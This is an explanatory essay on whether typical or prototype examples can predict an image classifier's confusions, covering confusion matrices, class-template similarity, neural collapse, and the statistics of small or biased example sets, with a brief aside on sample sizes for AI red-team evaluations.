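# Inferring a Classifier's Errors from Prototypical Examples, and the Risks of Generalising from Few Examples

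## Prototypes, exemplars and confusion matrices

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "goldfish". Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted using labelled pictures. A person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights one by one, so many people look at a few representative pictures of each class and infer from them how the network behaves and where it makes mistakes.

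Similarity between typical examples of two classes is some evidence that a classifier confuses them. For instance, someone who sees one typical picture of a brambling and one of a robin might notice that both birds have orange-brown plumage in places and conclude that the network mixes them up. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) compared these two classes inside a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the network's summaries of them were 80% similar. It also found differences, such as a spotted grey-white texture that counts towards "brambling". Inferring how many robins the network labels as bramblings from the similarity of the two summaries would require a further argument.

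### What a classifier computes

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, which record the colour at each point. Layer after layer transforms them until, just before the final layer, the picture has become a single list of numbers, often several hundred long. This list is the *embedding*, written $h(x)$ for a picture $x$. For each class $c$ the final layer holds a list of weights $w_c$ of the same length, the *class template*, and usually a constant $b_c$. Multiplying template and embedding entry by entry and adding up the products gives the class its score, or *logit*:

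$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It keeps their order, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

In a toy example with embeddings of only two numbers, the templates are (3, 1) for brambling, (2, 2) for robin and (−1, 2) for tench (a fish), and the constants are zero. A brambling photograph with the embedding (2, 1) gets the logits 7, 6 and 0. The softmax turns these into about 73% for brambling, 27% for robin and less than 0.1% for tench, so the network classifies the photograph correctly. Another brambling photograph, with the embedding (1, 2), gets the logits 5, 6 and 3, so the network misclassifies it as a robin.

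The templates also yield a number for how close two classes are inside the network, a *class similarity*. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, use the cosine of the angle between two templates, which ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

In the toy case, the cosines, calculated without any images, are 0.89 for brambling and robin, 0.32 for robin and tench, and −0.14 for brambling and tench.

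### Three things called a prototype

An *exemplar* is a single example, real or generated, that stands for a class or some other group of inputs. A *prototype* represents a whole class, but researchers use the word for three different kinds of object.

Sometimes a prototype is a real example that a person or an algorithm has selected from the data. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) applies this approach to handwritten postal digits. Its method keeps some 7s with a serif and some without, and passes over any 7 that looks too much like a 1. Two surveys, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), define prototypes in much the same way, as a small set of representative instances, and pair them with "criticisms", instances that the prototypes represent badly. A selected prototype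 depends on the data and on the selection rule. The selection may not use the trained network at all, in which case comparing two prototypes gives evidence about the images and only indirectly about the network. The digit method poses a further problem for finding confusions, because it discards the 7s that a classifier would most plausibly mistake for 1s.

A prototype can also be a generated image. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, define it as an input that maximises the logit of one class while keeping the network's internal activity close to what natural images produce. An optimiser creates the image by adjusting random pixels, so the image comes from the network's weights, although Tagade and Rumbelow used photographs of goldfish to tune the procedure. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) points out that generated prototypes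 may be physically impossible, and that this is harmless when the only aim is to tell categories apart. Such a prototype can still mislead a person who takes it for a real example of the class.

In the third usage a prototype is a vector. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) defines it as the class mean, the average of the embeddings of a class's $n_c$ examples:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i)$$

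Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The class template serves a similar purpose, but it comes from the final layer's weights and can be computed without examples. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that templates converge towards class means as training goes on, and that the network's answers come to match those of a simpler rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on this convergence to use the final-layer weights as a practical substitute for the class means. The quality of the substitute depends on how far training has gone. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, did not always see the convergence in the networks they examined. The theory predicts compact, roughly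 round clusters of embeddings, but they often found long ellipsoids stretching towards the origin.

A mean is a point in the network's internal space and usually matches no picture, so Dreyer and colleagues display the training image closest to it. Their means average how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction, rather than how strongly it was active. The 80% for brambling and robin is therefore the cosine similarity between two such averages, while a viewer compares the two photographs that stand in for them. The viewer's impression may agree with the cosine similarity, but it isn't guaranteed to.

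A mean can also hide subgroups within a class. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, Hoyt and Owen found two kinds of bag, one with a handle standing well clear of the body and one without. The two kinds formed widely separated clusters in the network's earlier layers but had apparently merged by the last ones. A single "typical bag" has to come from one of the two kinds or from somewhere between them. For a similar reason, Dreyer and colleagues allow several prototypes per class.

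### Reading a confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* is the standard record of which classes a network mixes up. To make one, someone runs the network on labelled test pictures and counts how often it predicts each class for pictures of each true class. In the usual convention, which *Neo* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2021) describes, rows are true classes and columns are predicted ones. The counts below are invented, and each percentage is a share of its row's total.

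| True class | Predicted brambling | Predicted robin | Predicted tench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 168 (84%) | 30 (15%) | 2 (1%) | 200 |
| Robin | 12 (24%) | 37 (74%) | 1 (2%) | 50 |
| Tench | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 98 (98%) | 100 |

The top row shows that the network labelled 168 of the 200 bramblings correctly, 30 as robins and 2 as tench. Bramblings labelled as robins (30) and robins labelled as bramblings (12) are counted in separate cells, and neither number determines the other.

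By raw count the first error looks far more common. But the test set holds four times as many bramblings as robins. *Row normalisation* corrects for this by dividing each count by its row total, which gives an estimate of the probability of predicting class $j$ when the true class is $i$:

$$\text{row}(M)_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}} \approx P(\text{predicted } j \mid \text{true } i)$$

The order now reverses, with 24% of robins classified as bramblings and only 15% of bramblings classified as robins. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, describe the result as the matrix a balanced test set would have produced, and warn that the rates become unstable for classes with few test pictures. With only 50 robins here, the 24% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so we can't really tell from these counts which error is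 more frequent.

Real confusion matrices can be asymmetric too. Hoyt and Owen give one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 test images in each. Their network classified 88 cats as dogs and 68 dogs as cats, and 36 planes as ships but only 7 ships as planes. The cosine similarity between two templates is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce the difference between 36 and 7. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) average the two directions before comparing confusions with template similarities, which makes the comparison possible but loses the information about which direction is more common.

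Row normalisation does not remove the distortion caused by unbalanced training data. A network trained mostly on bramblings tends to predict "brambling" too often, which inflates the brambling column whatever the birds look like. Erbani and colleagues therefore rescale rows and columns in turn until each sums to one. They trained networks on unbalanced samples of four image sets and compared how well different normalisations recovered the matrix of a network trained and tested on balanced data. Their method came closest throughout, though every method did worse as the imbalance grew.

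Confusion matrices don't show some similarities between classes. In the toy case, the classifier gave the first brambling a 27% probability of being a robin, but the matrix counts it simply as correct. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (2020) criticises confusion matrices for keeping only the top prediction, and notes that a classifier without errors yields a matrix with nothing off the diagonal, however similar some of its classes are. A network can therefore represent two classes similarly even if it seldom or never confuses them on the test set.

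### From pictures to errors, and from pictures to rules

The viewer with the two birds saw that the exemplars of two classes look alike and inferred that the network often assigns members of one class to the other. This inference holds only if the likeness a person sees matches a closeness inside the network, and that closeness produces actual errors.

The claim that similar classes get confused can predict errors only if we measure similarity without using those errors. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) instead treats two classes as similar to the classifier because it often confuses them. That is a reasonable way to group classes, but it makes the claim true by definition and therefore useless as a prediction.

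Filus and colleagues argue that where the similarities between a network's templates agree with its confusion matrix, one can infer the network's errors from its weights, without data or experiments. But checking that agreement for a given network requires a confusion matrix, and therefore labelled pictures, so the shortcut is useful only if agreement found on some networks also holds for others.

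People also generalise from a few examples. They notice what the exemplars of a class have in common and assume it holds for the whole class, or for the way the network recognises it. Tagade and Rumbelow generated an image for the ImageNet class "academic gown", saw a prominent light-skinned face in it, and guessed that the network would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned wearers. They rightly tested this guess on photographs, but many viewers would stop after generalising from the one image.

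Inferring errors from prototypes would be useful because a test set reveals only the errors it happens to contain, which for a large classifier are very few of the possible ones. The ImageNet validation set that Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) used in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* has 50,000 pictures for 1,000 classes. Each row of the confusion matrix therefore has about 50 pictures and 999 cells for wrong answers. If a network mistakes 2% of robins for bramblings, a sample of 50 robins will contain no such error more than a third of the time, so an empty cell is weak evidence that the confusion never happens. Tagade and Rumbelow make this their main argument for generated prototypes, which can in principle point to a failure that no test picture exhibits.

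In other settings there is no test set. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) is intended for places such as hospitals and banks, where privacy rules can make the original data unavailable. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate one internal channel of the classifier at a time. These pictures represent parts and textures, such as a tortoise's shell, rather than whole classes. The paper calls the method data-free, which is correct for the classifier's own data, but the generator was also trained on pictures, and that training affects how it depicts things.

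A specialist may not have time to go through a large dataset, so *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* recommends a handful of representative examples per class.

### Typical of what?

All of this depends on what counts as typical. Hoyt and Owen rank the images of each class from most to least typical. They note that the ranking is relative to the images gathered for training, which may not stay typical once the classifier is in use. If most of the robins in a collection sit on garden lawns, a robin on a lawn will count as typical, but pictures that later arrive from a woodland camera will come from a different population.

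Unusual members of a class also cause errors, which a display of typical pictures is unlikely to reveal. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted the mistakes of 962 models by cause and gave non-prototypical instances their own category.

The prototypes a method selects may also be unrepresentative of the dataset they came from. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) examined the ImageNet class "basketball" with a method that uses the trained network to select prototypes. At least one Black person appears in 53% of the training images, and at least one white person in about 55%. Among the prototypes, the shares were about 78% and 44%. The paper interprets this gap as a bias in what the network had learned. Someone who saw only the prototypes might have guessed that bias correctly but would have misjudged how often Black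 and white people appear in the training images.

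## Theory: when close prototypes imply confusion

A classifier mistakes a brambling for a robin when the robin logit is higher than the brambling logit. How often this happens depends on how far apart the two classes lie inside the network and on how widely the embeddings of bramblings scatter. A pair of prototypes gives some information about the distance but almost none about the scatter.

### The decision rule

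Let $i$ be the true class of an input and $j$ a rival class. Subtracting the logit of $i$ from the logit of $j$ gives the condition under which the network prefers $j$:

$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot h(x) + b_j - b_i > 0$$

With more than two classes, the logit for $j$ must also be higher than those for all the other classes. In the toy classifier, the robin template (2, 2) minus the brambling template (3, 1) is (−1, 1), so the robin logit is higher than the brambling logit whenever the second number of the embedding exceeds the first. This is why the network labelled the brambling at (2, 1) correctly and the one at (1, 2) wrongly. The embeddings at which two logits are equal form the *decision boundary*, which here is the diagonal where the embedding's two numbers are equal.

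Two changes can move this boundary while leaving the cosine between the templates at 0.89. If we add a constant of 2 to the robin logit, the brambling at (2, 1) scores 8 for robin and 7 for brambling, so the network now gets it wrong. If we instead double the robin template to (4, 4), the network makes the same error, with scores of 12 for robin and 7 for brambling.

The theory is simpler for a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean, as networks tend to do late in training. Such a classifier follows a special case of the rule above, with the class mean $\mu_c$ as the template and $-\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2/2$ as the constant. The boundary between two classes is then the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining their means.

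### From distance to an error rate

Suppose that the two means are a distance $D$ apart and that the embeddings of each class, measured along the line joining the means, follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the *spread*. A member of class $i$ ends up on the wrong side if it strays more than $D/2$ from its own mean towards the other one. That is a deviation of $D/2\sigma$ standard deviations, so the error rate is

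$$P(i \to j) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) gives the same formula for round clusters in any number of dimensions, since one can project everything onto the line between the centres. With more than two classes an exact formula is often out of reach. The two-class rate is then a ceiling on how often the network labels $i$ as $j$, because some of the embeddings that cross the boundary will be closer still to a third class.

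| Distance $D$ | Spread of $i$ | Spread of $j$ | $i$ labelled as $j$ | $j$ labelled as $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Doubling the spread at a distance of 4 makes errors about seven times as frequent. The network confuses the pair at distance 6 far more often than the pair in the top row, even though its prototypes are 1.5 times as far apart. The error rate depends only on the ratio of distance to spread, so ranking pairs by distance alone can give the wrong order.

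### Why a symmetric score cannot give the direction

In the bottom row the two classes have different spreads. The network labels 2.3% of the tighter class as the wider one and 15.9% of the wider class as the tighter one.

As with the planes and ships of CIFAR-10, a symmetric score cannot express this difference. If $s(i,j) = s(j,i)$, any function $f$ of the score predicts the same error rate in both directions, so at least one prediction is wrong whenever the true rates differ. The same is true of a viewer who judges only how alike two pictures are.

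Training may not leave the boundary midway between two such different classes. If both are equally common, the cut that minimises total errors lies about 1.66 from the mean of the tighter class, rather than 2. The error rates there are 4.8% for the tighter class and 12.1% for the wider one, so the asymmetry is smaller but remains. A cut at 1.33 would make both rates 9.1%. The error rates therefore also depend on the position of the boundary, which unequal class sizes in the training data can shift further.

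### Spread in which direction?

An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and a class can be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Only the spread along the line between the means can carry an example over the halfway boundary. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore use the ratio

$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{D_{ij}^2}$$

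where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the spread of class $i$ along the line towards class $j$. Because the numerator uses only class $i$, the value for $i$ towards $j$ can differ from the value for $j$ towards $i$, as the error rates do.

An older measure adds up the variances of both classes in all directions and divides by the squared distance between the means. It is symmetric but can be badly misleading. Suppose the means are 4 apart and each class has a variance of 1 in each of 101 directions, one of which is the line between the means. The older ratio is 202/16, or about 12.6, which looks like heavy overlap. But the directional ratio is 1/16, and the error rate for bell-shaped classes is still 2.3%.

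Real networks come close to this lopsided arrangement. Luthra and colleagues found that when networks learned from images without class labels, variation along the lines between classes shrank sharply during training, even where the total variation within classes stayed large. Similarly, *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that a model trained on 952,000 classes of living organisms preserves differences in appearance within a species, but in directions at right angles to the differences between species.

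This makes the spread hard to judge by eye. A dozen robin photographs may differ greatly in pose and background without any of that variety bringing robins closer to bramblings. It then causes no confusion between the two, though a viewer could reasonably conclude from it that robins are a wide class. Conversely, a change in plumage that a viewer would hardly notice might move a robin most of the way to the boundary.

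### How much the bell shape matters

The percentages in the table also assume a normal distribution. Suppose the distance is still 4 and the spread 1, but half of each class lies exactly one unit closer to the boundary than its mean and the other half exactly one unit farther away. The boundary is two units from each mean, so no example reaches it and the error rate is zero. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) makes the general point that the nearest-mean rule can make no errors even when classes have some spread.

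Suppose instead that 80% of the class lies half a unit behind the mean and 20% lies two units in front of it, or very slightly more. The mean and spread are almost unchanged, but a fifth of the class is now on the wrong side. By Cantelli's inequality, this is the worst case for these values. Luthra and colleagues use a simpler bound of $4\tilde V_{ij}$, which gives 25% here, and show that no bound based only on means and variances can replace the 4 with a smaller factor.

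So the same distance and spread are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 20%, and the 2.3% given by a bell curve is near the bottom of that range. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) similarly describes the normal assumption as fairly optimistic when estimating the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on such classes, though safer when the classes have similar variances.

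The 80–20 example is a class with a minority subgroup, like the bags with and without a protruding handle in Fashion-MNIST. A typical exemplar would come from the majority and lie far from the boundary.

### Chebyshev Prototype Risk

Dean and Sarkar (2024), in *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting*, combine separation and spread in a single number for each class. Each class's prototype is the mean of its training embeddings. They wanted to reduce this number during training so that a network would do better on new images.

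The first ingredient is the *prototype dissimilarity* of class $k$, which is one minus the average cosine between its prototype $p_k$ and the prototypes of the other $K-1$ classes:

$$DS_k = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(p_k, p_i)$$

It lies between 0 and 1 when the embeddings contain no negative numbers, as is common. The second quantity is the variance of the cosine between an example of class $k$ and that class's prototype, which Dean and Sarkar write as $\mathbf 1^{\top} S_k \mathbf 1$. The cosine is a sum of products, one for each position in the normalised embedding and prototype. $S_k$ is the matrix of covariances between those products, and its entries add up to the variance of the cosine.

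By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that any quantity lands at least a distance $c$ from its average is at most its variance divided by $c^2$. Putting $DS_k$ in the place of $c$ gives

$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\cos(h,p_k) - \mathbb E\cos(h,p_k)\big| \ge DS_k\Big] \le \frac{\mathbf 1^{\top} S_k \mathbf 1}{DS_k^2}$$

The right-hand side is the *Chebyshev Prototype Risk*. It falls when a class is compact or when its prototype points away from the others. A one-sided version, which covers only drops in the cosine, adds the variance to the denominator and so cannot exceed 1.

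The inequality does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, but interpreting it as a statement about errors requires much more. The derivation assumes a well-trained network that labels examples mainly by their angle to the class means. It also uses a large drop in an example's cosine to its own prototype as a "surrogate" for a wrong label. This surrogate is imperfect because an example close to a boundary can cross it after a small drop, and an example can have a large drop without moving towards any particular rival class.

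The published measurements show how wide this gap is. For a baseline network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the variance on test images averaged 0.0041 and the squared dissimilarity averaged 0.089. Their ratio is about 4.6%, but the network's error rate was 40.6%. The ratio of two averages isn't quite the average of the classes' ratios, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold discrepancy. An upper bound on the error can't be lower than the error, so the risk bounds something else. As a bound on the drop in cosine, it is very loose. The typical dissimilarity, 0.3, is nearly five standard deviations, and a normal distribution would put only about two examples in a million that far below the average.

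The ratio doesn't reliably rank networks either. When Dean and Sarkar trained the same network with a different loss function, Squentropy, the ratio on test images rose to about 11%, more than double the baseline's, while accuracy improved from 59.4% to 61.6%. On the training images the ratio did fall, as they expected. Their own method, which reduces the terms of the risk directly, reached 62.2% on average over twelve random training subsets. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to at most 67.2%. I think this is reasonable evidence that compact, separated classes help a network generalise.

 

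The measure also has a drawback for finding confusions. It averages over all the other classes, so the pair a person would most want to know about has almost no effect on the result. For example, suppose one of 100 classes has a prototype with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to one near-twin and 0.1 to each of the other 98. Its dissimilarity is 0.89, compared with 0.90 without the twin.

### Neural collapse

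So far the distances between classes could take any values. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, by Papyan, Han and Donoho, found that training tends to make them equal. Engineers often go on training after the network labels practically every training image correctly, and in this terminal phase the paper observed four changes, which it named *neural collapse*. Two of them are the convergence of templates and class means and the move towards the nearest-mean rule, both mentioned earlier. The embeddings of each class also shrink towards a single point. Finally, once one subtracts the overall average, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine between any two of the $C$ classes of

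$$\cos(i,j) = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For three classes this is −0.5, and the means form an equilateral triangle. For ten classes it is about −0.11, and for a thousand about −0.001. No arrangement can push all pairs further apart at once.

The evidence covers seven image datasets, three families of network and 480 trained models, all with equal or nearly equal numbers of training images per class. A theorem in the paper helps to explain why training might lead to equally spaced class means. If every class has the same round, bell-shaped scatter around its mean, and that scatter is very small, then equal spacing gives the lowest possible error for means of limited length. Most errors then come from the closest pair of classes, so it helps if no pair is closer than the others.

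If collapse were complete, every pair of classes would have the same similarity score between their means or templates, so ranking pairs by that score would be pointless. The paper goes further and concludes that there is "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two".

That conclusion follows because the regions that the network assigns to each class become identical in shape. It follows for new images only if they also scatter evenly. Suppose cats, dogs and ships have means 4 apart, and cats have a spread of 2 towards dogs but 1 towards ships. By the formula above, up to 15.9% of cats cross the boundary to dogs and 2.3% the boundary to ships, although the three prototypes are equally far apart.

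It is therefore crucial to know whether new images scatter evenly, and collapse on the training images cannot tell us. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the variation within classes often collapsed for training images but not for test images. Larger training sets made the test embeddings more compact and the training embeddings less so. Consistent with this, one ImageNet network in the original collapse paper labelled nearly all its training images correctly but got more than a third of the test images wrong. Estimating $\sigma$ from training images late in training will give a value near zero, and the formula will then predict almost no errors.

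### What survives the collapse

Full collapse also needs conditions that many classifiers don't meet. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists three: balanced classes, labels without noise, and at most one more class than the embedding has dimensions. A network with 1,000 classes and 512-dimensional embeddings therefore cannot space its class means equally. Even where the conditions hold, exact collapse is a property of idealised models. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) studies embeddings that are only close to collapse, and notes that measures of spread within classes commonly settle closer to zero than measures of equal spacing, so some differences in distance between classes remain.

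In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) examined whether those differences reflect which classes resemble each other, tracking networks as they trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad groups first. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, needed 6 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy at telling apart three groups such as animals and artefacts, compared with 64 passes for random groups of the same sizes. They also compared the distances between classes inside the network with the distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The correlation rose to about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. On this evidence, a network represents relations between classes better halfway through training than at the end.

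Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that more structure remained at the end of training. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The embeddings formed five clusters, as collapse predicts, but within each cluster the two original classes were still in separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues then clustered the embeddings and recovered the ten classes well enough to train a final layer with over 93% accuracy on test images.

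Merged CIFAR-100 classes separated better overall when they were merged at random than when they were related. Among the related classes, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though buses, pickup trucks and trains separated from the two-wheelers.

Training didn't require these networks to tell the merged classes apart, so the result doesn't show directly that similar classes with *different* labels stay close. Yang and colleagues came closer to showing this in a second experiment, where they split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to the other classes. But random halves are an extreme case of similar classes. The effects also depend on the network, since the subgroups in the merged classes appeared in two families of network but not in a third, VGG.

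The two papers are compatible because a pattern can fade without disappearing, and clustering can detect differences that are tiny compared with the distances between labels. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) adds that the result depends on what is measured. It recorded, for each class, which units in a layer tend to be active together. Late in training, these co-activation patterns became more variable within a class and moved away from equal spacing, while the embeddings were collapsing. So a network whose template cosines are nearly equal may still hold information about which classes are alike.

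### What closeness can predict

If all classes have about the same spread in every relevant direction and the boundaries lie midway between prototypes, the error rate falls steadily as the distance between prototypes grows. Ranking pairs of classes by closeness then also ranks them by how often the network confuses them. By itself, similarity between prototypes can provide at most this ranking, not the error rates or which class in a pair is more often mistaken for the other.

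Ranking pairs of classes by distance can still give the right order of confusion when their spreads differ somewhat. A pair at distance 6 is confused more often than a pair at distance 4 only if its spread is more than 1.5 times as large. Closeness should therefore work well for coarse comparisons, such as whether bramblings are more likely to be misclassified as robins or as tench, and less well for choosing among several similar birds. Neural collapse makes closeness less reliable because it evens out the distances while the spreads of new images remain unequal.

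Using cosines requires one more assumption, that all the means have the same length. At a cosine of 0.5, two means of length 1 are 1 apart, while two means of length 5 are 5 apart.

To predict how often two classes are confused, and in which direction, one also needs to know where the boundary lies and how far each class spreads towards the other on images outside the training set. The boundary can be computed from the weights alone. Measuring the spread requires labelled images, which could also be used to fill in a confusion matrix, but when errors are rare, the spread gives a better estimate from the same images. Suppose a network mistakes one robin in a thousand for a brambling. A sample of 50 robins will usually contain no such error, but one can still measure the average and spread of the difference between the robin and brambling logits. If the differences follow a bell curve, these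 two figures will typically put the error rate between 0.03% and 0.3%. However, 50 images can't confirm that the bell curve holds so far from the average, and a small subgroup of brambling-like robins would be enough to make the estimate much too low.

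## Theory: what a small or selected set of examples can establish

A person who looks at a few pictures of robins can easily miss a subgroup that resembles bramblings. There may be too few pictures, the procedure that chose them may favour some kinds over others, or the pictures may be too much alike. Adding pictures fixes only the first problem, because a larger display will have the same fault if the procedure is biased or every picture comes from one source.

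### Too few examples

Suppose that 10% of robins are juveniles, which lack the red breast. Then $n$ random pictures of robins include no juvenile with probability $0.9^n$, which is 59% for five pictures and 12% for twenty. It takes 29 pictures to bring this probability below 5%. A class with several subgroups is harder to cover. If it consists of ten equally common kinds, twenty random pictures miss at least one of them 79% of the time.

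The same calculation, run backwards, gives a limit on errors that nobody has seen yet. If the network's error rate is $p$, then $n$ random pictures contain no error with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. At any error rate above the limit, a sample without errors would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30. The approximation is too high for smaller samples, as the table shows.

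| Random examples | Chance of missing a 10% subgroup | Exact 95% limit after zero errors | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 6% |

With 50 pictures per class, an empty cell in an ImageNet confusion matrix is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Larger tests have the same problem with rarer errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI systems. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. But a system that gives one harmful answer per thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing a test of that size, and it would take almost 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

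The limit also applies only to the population that the sample represents. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule can apply to a subgroup, such as an age group. The relevant $n$ is then the subgroup's size. If a network labels 50 robins correctly and five of them are juveniles, its error rate on juveniles could still be as high as 45%.

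A few examples can still establish some things. One misclassified robin proves that the network makes such errors, and one robin in a wood refutes the rule that all robins in the collection sit on lawns. If five robins chosen at random from the collection all sit on lawns, we can be 95% confident that at least 55% of the robins in it do. This is good evidence that lawns are common, but it falls far short of showing that every robin sits on one.

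We can also estimate how much of a class belongs to kinds that nobody has seen. A classic estimate by Good and Turing divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of examples. If four of twenty robins are each the only one of their kind in the sample, about 20% of all robins probably belong to kinds missing from it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this unseen share for kinds of failure, which stays valid however long the tester keeps sampling. The paper compares the limit with the true share in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a known collection of 4,961. Such estimates depend on how finely someone divides the examples into kinds. A viewer who does not notice that juvenile robins differ from adults will not count them as a separate kind.

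### Examples chosen by a biased procedure

All these figures assume random sampling. Suppose a network correctly labels 90% of all robins and 90% of the 500 robins photographed in snow, so snow makes no difference to its accuracy. A tool displays 20 of the snow pictures. It favours pictures with a high loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer was), so 18 of the 20 are errors. A viewer could reasonably think that the network fails on 90% of robins in snow, when the true figure is 10%.

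The group of snow pictures contains 50 errors and 450 correct answers, so 20 pictures drawn at random would contain about two errors. They would contain 18 or more only about once in six quadrillion draws, so the small sample size does not explain why the tool's 20 pictures included 18 errors. The tool displayed 36% of the errors but only 0.44% of the correct answers, which made an error 81 times as likely to appear. Someone who knew these two rates could work out the true accuracy from the displayed pictures, but no one could infer the rates from the pictures alone.

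The display doesn't even show that the classifier does worse on snow than on other backgrounds. If the classifier were equally accurate on 500 pictures of robins on grass, the tool would produce an equally alarming display from those. To find out whether snow matters, the viewer needs the error rate for all 500 snow pictures, or for a random sample of them, and the corresponding rate for another group. Algorithms that search for slices on which a model often errs can produce such displays, and researchers have tested how people interpret them.

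Prototypes have the opposite bias. If a method shows the 20 most typical of 500 robins and the juveniles rank at the bottom, the chance of missing them is 100% rather than 12%. Adding the least typical examples, called criticisms, didn't restore the balance in the basketball class that *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* examined. The prototypes over-represented Black people and the criticisms under-represented them, with about 20% of the criticisms showing at least one Black person, compared with 53% of the training images.

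### Examples that are too alike

Every attribute that the displayed examples share is a candidate rule, and some agreement is due to chance. Suppose that a viewer notes 20 independent yes/no attributes of each picture, such as whether the bird faces left, and that each is present in half of the class. For $n$ random pictures to agree on an attribute, all must have it or all must lack it, which happens with probability $2\cdot(1/2)^n = 2^{1-n}$. The expected number of shared attributes is therefore

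$$20\cdot 2^{1-n}$$

The expected number of accidental agreements is 10 for two pictures, 1.25 for five and 0.04 for ten. Even with five pictures, there is a 72% chance of at least one accidental agreement, and a viewer looking for a pattern will probably find it.

The more common an attribute is, the more pictures it usually takes to find an exception. If 90% of the class has an attribute, five random pictures all have it 59% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a missed subgroup, because the viewer sees an apparently universal rule whenever the sample contains none of the 10% that are exceptions.

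If all the pictures come from one source, they share some attributes no matter how many there are. Suppose one garden camera took them all, and its position fixes six of the 20 attributes, including the lawn and the angle of view. The expected number of shared attributes is then $6 + 14\cdot 2^{1-n}$, which is 6.9 for five pictures and about 6 for a thousand. The six fixed attributes, alone or in combination, give 63 rules that fit every picture, and more pictures from this camera can't rule out any of them. One picture of a robin away from a lawn would eliminate the 32 rules that require a lawn. A network trained only on this camera's pictures may likewise learn to recognise the lawn instead of the bird.

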